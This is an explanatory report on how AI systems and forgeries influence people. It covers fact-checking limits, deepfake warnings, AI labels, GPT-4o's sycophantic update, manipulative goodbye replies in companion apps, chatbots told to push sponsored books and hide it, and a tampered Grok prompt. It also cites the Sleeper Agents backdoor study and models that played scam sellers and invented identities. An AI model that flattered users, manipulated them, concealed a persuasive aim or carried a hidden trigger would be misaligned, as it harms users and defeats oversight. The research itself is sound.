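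The study shows that a system designed to catch false statements can miss most of the influence on a public decision, but it doesn't show that anyone was manipulating readers. A newspaper that reports an unexplained death may simply be doing its job, and "unflagged" doesn't mean that fact-checkers had examined a story and found every sentence true. The figures are also estimates of what people intended to do, and the researchers had to predict the effect of most links from experiments on a smaller number.

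### Why fact-checking misses the problem

A fact-checker usually compares one statement at a time with the evidence. This works against a false claim about microchips in vaccines, but not against the chatbot's five facts about the fund, because each is true and they mislead only in combination.

Costello and colleagues had an AI system with web access fact-check the model's claims, scoring them from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). When the researchers required the model to be accurate, its claims in favour of conspiracy theories averaged 85.6 and its claims against them averaged 89.9. The scores hardly differed, even though the model was arguing for opposite conclusions and nearly all the theories were false. The researchers distinguish between the local truth of each claim and the global truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the first may be only weakly related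 to the second.

A transcript also does not show what the speaker left out. Someone checking the companion app's messages could confirm that the last two dinners went badly without learning that the widower had enjoyed four others. A valid C2PA signature would not reveal the omission, because it does not certify that the signer included everything.

Fact-checkers also rarely see private conversations. One correction to a newspaper story can reach many of its readers, but a chatbot may write something different for each user that no one else ever reads. A company could automatically check its chatbot's claims as the chatbot writes them, but a program that judged each claim separately would still pass all five facts about the fund.

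### Checking for missing context

A checker could instead ask whether a reader would draw a different conclusion after learning what the speaker left out. This test would help with the story of the vaccinated person who died. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in an age group die in an ordinary year. If 10 million of them get vaccinated, about 385 will die within the next two weeks even if the vaccine is harmless. A reader who knows this will find a single death much less alarming.

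But every story leaves out most facts, so the checker has to decide which omissions matter. The number of ordinary deaths seems an easy case, but it's harder to say whether a story about vaccine side effects must also mention the risks of the disease, or vice versa. People who disagree about vaccination will probably disagree about this too. The checker's note would also be a selection of true statements, so readers could suspect it for the same reason they suspect the story.

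Liang and colleagues' work suggests that such judgements are difficult. They asked people to label chatbot replies for paltering and the other three habits. Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. An AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority verdict means little when the raters barely agree. On replies where at least 80% of the raters agreed, the AI judge gave the same answer as they did every time.

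This suggests that checkers could handle only the clear cases, perhaps automatically. They would miss a lot of misleading content but make fewer arbitrary decisions. Another way to reduce disagreement is to decide in advance which facts a speaker must always give, such as the side effects listed in a medicine's leaflet. A fixed list works better for formal disclosures, such as those for investment funds, than for everyday communication, such as dinner invitations.

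A chatbot's omissions could also be audited in a way that a newspaper's could not. If a company logged both the facts its chatbot retrieved and those it passed on, an auditor could compare the two over thousands of conversations. A chatbot that retrieved equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts about a fund, but passed on mainly the favourable ones, would stand out even if no single omission looked wrong. The auditor would still have to decide which facts counted as favourable, and would need access to conversations that users thought were private. The log also would not include facts the chatbot never looked for.

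## Does knowing that content is fake or made by AI remove its influence?

After a file or caller is checked, somebody still has to act on the result. This is easy for the accounts clerk, who has no reason to pay if a colleague tells her during the call that the voice is a clone. But many forgeries aim to change what people think of someone, and a warning may not undo the impression a fake video makes.

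Platforms can label a video as showing something that never happened, or label an argument as written by AI. The first label removes the video's value as evidence, so a person who ignores it is making a mistake. Ignoring the second may not be a mistake, because learning that AI wrote an argument doesn't change the argument's facts or inferences. The experiments on the two labels therefore need separate treatment.

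### A confession that nobody made

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first two, people watched what looked like secret footage from a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. AI software generated that video after training on three minutes of an actor telling an unrelated story.

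Some participants first read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Others were only reminded that deepfakes exist, or got no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

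| Share who judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Reminder that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (bribe)** | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| **Experiment 2 (bribe)** | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| **Experiment 3 (eating meat)** | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

The warning reduced the fake content's influence but did not remove it. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 without the warning, 0.62 with it, and −0.29 in the control group. In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

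After reading the warning, 69% of viewers in the first experiment, 82% in the second and 60% in the third thought the video was fake. Most who thought so pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. About half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments).

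Someone who is sure that a confession is fake should answer "impossible to say", but some of these people may not have been sure. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the answers. Suppose a viewer starts with even odds that Carter is guilty, thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake, and would take a genuine confession as proof. She should put the probability of guilt at 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%, which is a reasonable "maybe yes". A stricter test would include only viewers who were certain that the video was fake.

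Another difficulty is that the setting was fictional, so viewers may have judged Carter as they would a film character, who can be guilty even though everyone knows the film is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations, although nobody's written answer showed confusion about the set-up.

Warnings can also weaken good evidence. The researchers falsely told some people that a genuine video of Carter's confession was a deepfake. This group's average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw the video without a warning. A detector's false alarm or a guilty official's false denial could have the same effect. The general reminder also lowered the rating, to 1.49, without making people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such reminders at all.

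### Discrediting the witness

A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same partial effect in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had only read about the crash.

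The researchers also tried to make the warning more effective by undermining the woman's credibility. In the first experiment they gave her an Indian accent, which they expected British listeners to trust less. People believed her more, perhaps because artificial speech is harder to spot in an unfamiliar accent. In the second, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The hostile introduction lowered guilt ratings, but the warning, shown before the video, then made less difference, possibly because there was less influence to remove. Together, the warning and the hostile introduction only roughly halved the video's effect.

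If the video was fake, the woman had accused nobody, so her convictions should not have mattered to a viewer who believed the warning. The reported statistics imply that her convictions still mattered to warned viewers. Perhaps they kept thinking of her as a real witness, or took "likely to be false" literally and allowed for the chance that she was one.

Spearing and colleagues offer another explanation from research on corrected misinformation. People build a mental account of an event, and a warning that removes the culprit leaves a gap in it. With nobody else to blame for the crash, they may go back to blaming the politician. If so, a warning should work better when it also explains what really happened, for example by naming the real driver. Spearing and colleagues also cite an experiment with a misleading AI-written text. Telling people that generative AI makes errors did not by itself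 reduce the text's effect, but combining that warning with a later correction eliminated the effect.

### Labels that people remember

Other evidence is more favourable to labels. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as an actual video or a deepfake. Later in the same session, participants read the statements from the clips and correctly recalled the labels for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips. Their average opinion of Biden did not change significantly.

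Remembering that a clip is fake doesn't mean disregarding it, though, and most of the warned viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments also knew that the confession was fake. Participants were also already familiar with Biden, so one more clip added little to what they thought of him, whereas nearly everything viewers knew about Carter came from one video. Some of the fake statements were outlandish (in one, Biden said that nobody in the United States should own anything other than a musket), so participants could sometimes have guessed the label. Nobody watched the clips without labels, so we can't tell from the study how much the labels helped.

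Viewers' familiarity with a politician may not always protect that politician from the effects of a deepfake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of the research, describes an experiment in which deepfakes worsened viewers' attitudes to the politicians depicted, even though the viewers did not rate the videos as credible.

The wording of a label also matters. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. On average, labels modestly reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. In the first experiment, a label calling the image "manipulated" reduced belief by about twice as much as one calling it "AI-generated". The "AI-generated" label also had almost no effect on whether people said they would share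 the post. Viewers who see that label learn how the image was made, but they still have to judge for themselves whether it is misleading.

### When AI wrote the argument

An AI label on a written argument gives readers even less reason to doubt it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

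The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. In the AI-label group, 94.6% of readers believed the label, but it had no significant effect on how much they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. The comparison with unlabelled messages was uncertain by just under 2 points either way, so the label could have slightly reduced the persuasion but not removed most of it.

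The choice of messages limits how far this result applies. The messages were logical and based on evidence, the researchers had corrected any factual errors, and few people had strong views on the policies they discussed. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. A plainer label might do more to reduce the influence of an emotional or inaccurate message. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) found that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI.

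Ignoring such a label can be reasonable. GPT-4's figure for how heat weakens steel would have been just as true if an engineer had written it, and the conspiracy believer could look it up. A fake confession is different, because a confession is evidence only if the person really made it.

This defence is weaker when readers cannot check the facts. They then have good reason to ask how reliable the author is, but they learn little about that from the label "AI-generated". In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o made far more false claims when it was allowed to lie than when it was instructed to be accurate, and the label would have been true of both versions.

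### Why some studies find a penalty

Several studies have found that people do judge AI sources less favourably. Noels and colleagues describe one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when identical arguments were labelled as human, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages more when the label named AI instead of health authorities. Both studies measured opinions of the message or its source, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured support for a policy before and after reading. People can think less of a message and still move towards its conclusion. Noels and colleagues also describe a study in which revealing that AI had written some advice made its source seem less competent but did not change people's intention to use the advice.

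That doesn't explain every penalty, because Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did measure changes in belief. Participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such difference among 955 people who talked to a similar chatbot presented as either an AI or an "expert".

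Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, or that distrust of chatbots has grown since the earlier study. Their team also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This could have inflated the effect of the human label if the doubters were harder to persuade, although the two groups had similar initial beliefs. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis, where only 45% of those who talked to the "expert" clearly described a human. They still found no difference when they excluded those who had detected the AI, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

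Neither experiment included the same debate without a label, so in Ballot and colleagues' study, the AI label may have made the chatbot less persuasive, or the false human label may have made it more persuasive. A rule requiring AI labels would add true labels to messages that had none, so the comparison with unlabelled messages is the more useful guide to its effects. The difference between the AI and human labels matters more for a chatbot that poses as a person, because posing as one might make it more persuasive.

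### Disclosing the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared labelled and unlabelled AI in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, based on the EU's design for labelling AI-generated content. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, how it would use facts and evidence, and an order to conceal its persuasive goal. The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups.

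| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| **No notice** | 12.6 points |
| **AI label** | 13.1 points |
| **AI label and the chatbot's instructions** | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% of people said they had been talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

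The instructions did tell people something new. Participants who saw them seem to have given the chatbot's arguments less weight, like a customer who knows that the fund's chatbot picks out favourable facts. They argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. Information about political bias may work similarly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that such information made people less likely to call a chatbot persuasive.

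The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the goal from the effect of reading an order to hide it, which would make almost anyone suspicious. A company required to disclose its instructions would probably delete that order. The effect might also fade as people got used to such notices. Because the notice gives no information about whether the chatbot's claims are true, it could weaken a sound public health message as well as a misleading sales pitch.

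Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, so they recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit. But even an honest operator may have little to report. If the widower's companion learned to keep him at home because its training rewarded long conversations, that aim might not appear in its instructions.

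## What if the manipulator is a genuine AI system that the person trusts?

Identity checks are designed to catch impostors. If the accounts clerk calls the finance director back and he confirms the payment, she can pay. She already had good reasons to trust him, and the call only shows that the request came from him, so those reasons apply to it.

The widower's companion app would pass a similar check. The result might make him feel safer, although he would learn nothing about why he keeps staying in.

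### Three questions about a trusted system

Someone who asks whether a chatbot can be trusted may have any of three questions in mind.

1. **Is this the real system?** The user may have downloaded a copycat app.
2. **Is it working as its maker intended?** A genuine system can have a fault, or someone may have altered it.
3. **Does it serve the user?** A system can work exactly as intended and still put its maker or an advertiser first.

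Authentication tests only whether the system is real, but people might take it as an answer to all three questions. Bruce Schneier, who described semantic attacks in 2000, explains why in *AI and Trust* (2023). He distinguishes trust in a friend, which depends on the friend's intentions, from trust in a service, which depends on laws and security measures that make it behave predictably. For example, you can trust either a friend or the post office to deliver a package across town, but for different reasons.

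Schneier argues that people already mistake companies for friends. He expects AI to make this worse, because chatbots talk like people and a personal assistant needs to know intimate things about its user. He calls today's internet services "double agents" because people use them as if they worked only for the user, when they also work for their owners. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't easily tell whether it is the best deal or the hotel paid the AI company.

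This argument is about motive, which is not evidence of how any particular system behaves. Companies also have reasons to treat customers well, and Schneier acknowledges that reputation and the law limit what they do. His essay was mostly a prediction, but there is now evidence on several ways a genuine system can work against its user.

### Training for approval

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

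OpenAI scores its models' replies on several measures during training, and the GPT‑4o update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues had produced similar behaviour in a small model with simulated users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

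Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had reacted well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model is good at winning approval.

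An identity check would have found nothing wrong, since this was the real ChatGPT, though OpenAI said it was not working as intended. The company quickly reversed the update and promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over such behaviour, even when a model's metrics looked good. Users noticed this change because it was sudden. If a model became more flattering over a year, they would have less to compare it with.

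Other evidence suggests that users' ratings can be a poor measure of whether a system serves them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it than people who used a non-sycophantic one. Yet they rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The finding covers only what people said they were willing to do, so some may have made up with the other person anyway.

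### When a user says goodbye

Companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions usually gain when people use their apps for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They held 200 conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". No human users took part in these conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells".

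The researchers classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A human friend might also say "You're leaving already?", so the 37.4% depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The audit also can't show that the companies designed these replies. Character.ai advertises "user-created Characters", for example, so some of the clinginess may come from whoever wrote the character. But Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

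To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary goodbye** | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| **"Before you go, I want to say one more thing"** | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
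| **Grabbing the user's arm (described in words)** | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| **Complaining that the user had not answered** | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| **"You're leaving already?"** | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| **Begging the user to stay** | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

According to the abstract, manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". That figure seems to come from the number of messages people sent after the most effective reply, and it is so large partly because people hardly ever wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. The same reply kept people in the chat about six times as long, or 82 extra seconds. It also promised more information, which gave people an obvious reason to write back.

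Questionnaires linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. In a later experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app. A company that tracks only conversation length could therefore keep using a tactic that drives customers away.

Eighty-two seconds is a short time, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who had been attached to a chatbot for months might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore such remarks. The tactic also depends on people saying goodbye, which they did in only 12% to 23% of the conversations in three other datasets.

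### Recommendations that someone paid for

Researchers have now tested a question very close to Schneier's about the hotel. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which instructions gently steered 23 leading models towards sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

That experiment measured models' recommendations, which people may ignore. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested people's choices by asking 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

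| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page that listed sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **Chatbot that showed sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot with instructions to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

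Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. The detection score is the average across participants.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The models seldom invented facts when given this instruction. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and they were far more likely to add caveats to unsponsored books. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model played down the alternatives, although this is a correlation.

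The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice roughly halved a political chatbot's influence. A "Sponsored" label may do less because it identifies the product but doesn't show how the chatbot will argue for it.

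It isn't clear that the book buyers were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. Learning which books were sponsored lowered that share by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. By this rough measure, people ended up with different books that they valued about as much. The harm is clearer when someone pays twice as much for a flight.

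When OpenAI began showing advertisements to some US users of ChatGPT in February 2026, it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they do not affect the chatbot's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the test would exclude users under 18 and keep advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system selects the advertisements and another writes the replies. If so, the advertisements are more like the sponsored results on Salvi and colleagues' search page than like their persuasive chatbot.

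Users cannot confirm from the conversation that this separation holds. Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026) reports that, from January, OpenAI must publish a register of its advertisements in the European Union. The register will list each advertiser and how that advertiser targeted people, but it won't show whether anyone influenced an ordinary answer.

Company policies can also change. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that OpenAI removed a statement from its shopping documentation that partnerships did not influence product results. The removal does not establish that partnerships now influence results, and the page still states that product results are not advertisements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which are business-sponsored chatbots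 that users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. Because users reach the chatbot through an advertisement, they have at least a clue about whose interests it serves.

### Suggestions with a slant

A writing assistant can influence its user without arguing for anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without AI. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's view.

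People may not notice this influence because they can always reject a suggestion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions replaced much of the writers' own thinking about what to say and how to word it, yet they felt fully in control because they could edit the result.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a newer study, led by researchers at Cornell University, in which participants answered survey questions on issues such as the death penalty while some of them saw biased AI suggestions. Those participants' views moved towards the AI's position even if they used none of its text. Telling people before or after the task that the AI was biased made no difference. Warnings helped even less here than in the bookshop, perhaps because people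 who think they wrote an opinion themselves see nothing to correct.

Slanted summaries in search results have similar effects. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position.

In the two writing experiments, the researchers created the slant, so the results show what a biased assistant can do, not how biased commercial ones are. A model can also pick up a slant from its training data without the company intending it. The company might want to fix that fault, but to the user it would look the same as a deliberate slant.

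### When someone has altered the system

A chatbot's instructions are easy to change. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI reduced much of the problem late one Sunday night by editing ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The edit was meant to help users, but anyone with the same access could make a harmful one.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users were still dealing with the real Grok on its own account, and they noticed the change because the replies were so out of place. The bookshop chatbot that was instructed to hide its aim was much harder to catch.

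A hidden aim could also come from training, which leaves no suspicious instruction to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers controlled the training, and the hidden behaviour involved code, not persuasion. It is much less certain that an intruder or a dishonest employee could put a hidden aim into a commercial model, keep it secret and use it to influence people effectively. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which would make such an aim harder to find.

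Authentication can detect some tampering. If a company publishes a hash of a finished model, anyone who holds a copy can check whether it has changed since, just as a validator checks a signed photograph. This check would not reveal a change made before the company computed the hash, and it would not help someone who uses the model through a website and has no access to the file.

### Serious harms and real benefits

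Some people have accused chatbots of contributing to deaths and delusions. In October 2024, for example, a Florida mother sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A legal complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement leaves it untested.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its model behaved sycophantically and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that a small percentage of companion app users disclose mental health crises to the apps, which often respond inadequately or even harmfully. This evidence does not show how many users became ill or died because of what chatbots wrote.

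Estimating that number would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will have a crisis in any given week whatever the chatbot writes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. But a chatbot could contribute to one person's death without visibly changing the overall rate, so the lack of a population-wide estimate doesn't refute an individual allegation.

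Trusted systems also help people. According to De Freitas and colleagues, earlier research found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to show what happens over months. The widower's app could make each evening less lonely and still leave him with fewer friends by the end of the year. If he distrusted every AI system, he would avoid that risk but also lose the comfort.

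### What disclosure and agent credentials would add

An AI label would tell the widower nothing new. Schneier's worry applies even when people know they are talking to a chatbot, because they may still treat it as a friend. The participants who talked to Jessie knew it was an AI companion. Yet in the 250 conversations researchers examined that continued after a manipulative reply, 43% of the participants answered politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

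Agent credentials are a proposed identity check for AI agents, systems that can act for someone, for instance by booking a flight. A credential would be a signed digital record that identifies the agent and who is responsible for it. It could help people detect impersonation, whether an airline needs to confirm that a customer authorised an agent to book or a customer needs to recognise a fake agent that claims to come from a bank.

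A credential is less useful when the agent is genuine. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick describes a hypothetical nurse who tells her employer's chatbot about her burnout and money troubles, then asks it whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. A credential would confirm that the hospital provides the chatbot, which she already knows, but it would not show whether the hospital has told the chatbot to fill the shifts.

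A credential could also record who pays for an agent, which would help when the sponsor is not obvious. It could include a hash of the agent's instructions, so that users could check that they match the ones an independent auditor approved. This check might have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok, but not the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because the model learned that in training rather than from its instructions.

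## Are forgery and psychological exploitation separate routes or layers of one attack?

The accounts clerk's caller relied almost entirely on a fake voice, while the widower's companion app faked nothing. Many real frauds are harder to classify because they combine a false identity with weeks of friendly conversation or a few minutes of pressure. Forgery and exploitation could plausibly be related in three ways, which suggest different places to put a defence.

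### Three views

Forgery and exploitation might be separate routes, since each can succeed without the other. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, describes a gang that police suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans online. If software checked the faces, the gang had no one's fear or loneliness to exploit, whereas the widower's app works only by exploiting such feelings. The remedies also differ, because better face-matching software might protect a lender but wouldn't help the widower, who might instead benefit from a more active social life.

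Forgery and psychological exploitation might instead be layers of one attack. A false identity gives the victim someone to trust, and that trust makes the victim less likely to check the identity. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) mentions a French woman who lost €830,000 to a fraudster who used AI to pose as Brad Pitt. The fraud depended on both the false identity and the long manipulation.

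One AI model can now supply both layers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) prompted ten models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the victim pays for delivery of a "free" item. Eight models played the part in almost every conversation, and when a model played it, the buyer paid 73% of the time. Only one kind of buyer stopped the scam, but the most willing models got around this by inventing an identity.

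The remaining view is that forgery is just one tool of exploitation, because all deception exploits what people already expect. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer argued that people tend to perceive what they expect to perceive, and that they need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected. In one experiment he described, people briefly saw playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as red spades, and identified the normal cards faster and more accurately.

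Military planners have a related rule, Magruder's principle, that it is easier to reinforce an enemy's existing belief than to change it. In 1944, German commanders expected the Allies to invade France near Calais. The Allies fed that belief with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from double agents, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings in Normandy. These elaborate forgeries worked largely because they supported what the Germans already believed. A request to pay an invoice similarly fits what an accounts clerk expects from her director.

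Heuer's account explains why an unremarkable forgery can succeed, and it predicts that forgers will imitate routine requests. But it doesn't make forgery a kind of exploited cognition. Forgeries can also fool software that compares faces, which has expectations only metaphorically. And if relying on any expectation counted as exploitation, the term would no longer distinguish the clerk, who had good reason to trust a familiar voice, from someone whose panic stops them thinking. Heuer treated expectations as an unavoidable part of perception, not a defect.

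### What the fake video call added at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, saying that a secret transaction had to be carried out. He then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to Kong's *Everyone looked real*, a newspaper report of the police account. The employee authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

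The message invoked authority and secrecy, but on its own it had made him suspicious. Becker's Hospital Review's *How a deepfake CFO scammed a company out of $25M*, which relays a CNN report, and China Daily (2024) both link his change in attitude to the people he saw on the call. The video added a face he associated with that authority and a group of colleagues whose presence made the request look normal.

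The forgery was weaker than a live deepfake. According to the Hong Kong government, police believed that the fraudsters made the video in advance from public clips, so the employee had no real interaction with them. The fraudsters gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fake CFO spent most of the call telling the employee where to send money and finished in a hurry.

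The employee could have exposed the recording by asking a question that needed a specific answer. But someone taking orders from a chief financial officer may not feel free to interrupt, and a hurried ending leaves little time for questions. The demand for secrecy also gave him a reason not to discuss the payments with anyone else. The pretext, which the video made believable, discouraged him from checking whether the video was real.

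This is good evidence for the layers view, because removing either layer would probably have stopped the fraud. Without the video, the employee would have had only a message he distrusted, and he might have called the head office before paying if not for the secrecy. The Macao government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* reports that employees discovered the deception when they contacted headquarters, after the money had gone.

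These are inferences from one case, based on accounts from the police and a victim who by then knew he had been fooled. A more trusting employee might have paid because of the message alone, and the video would have made no difference.

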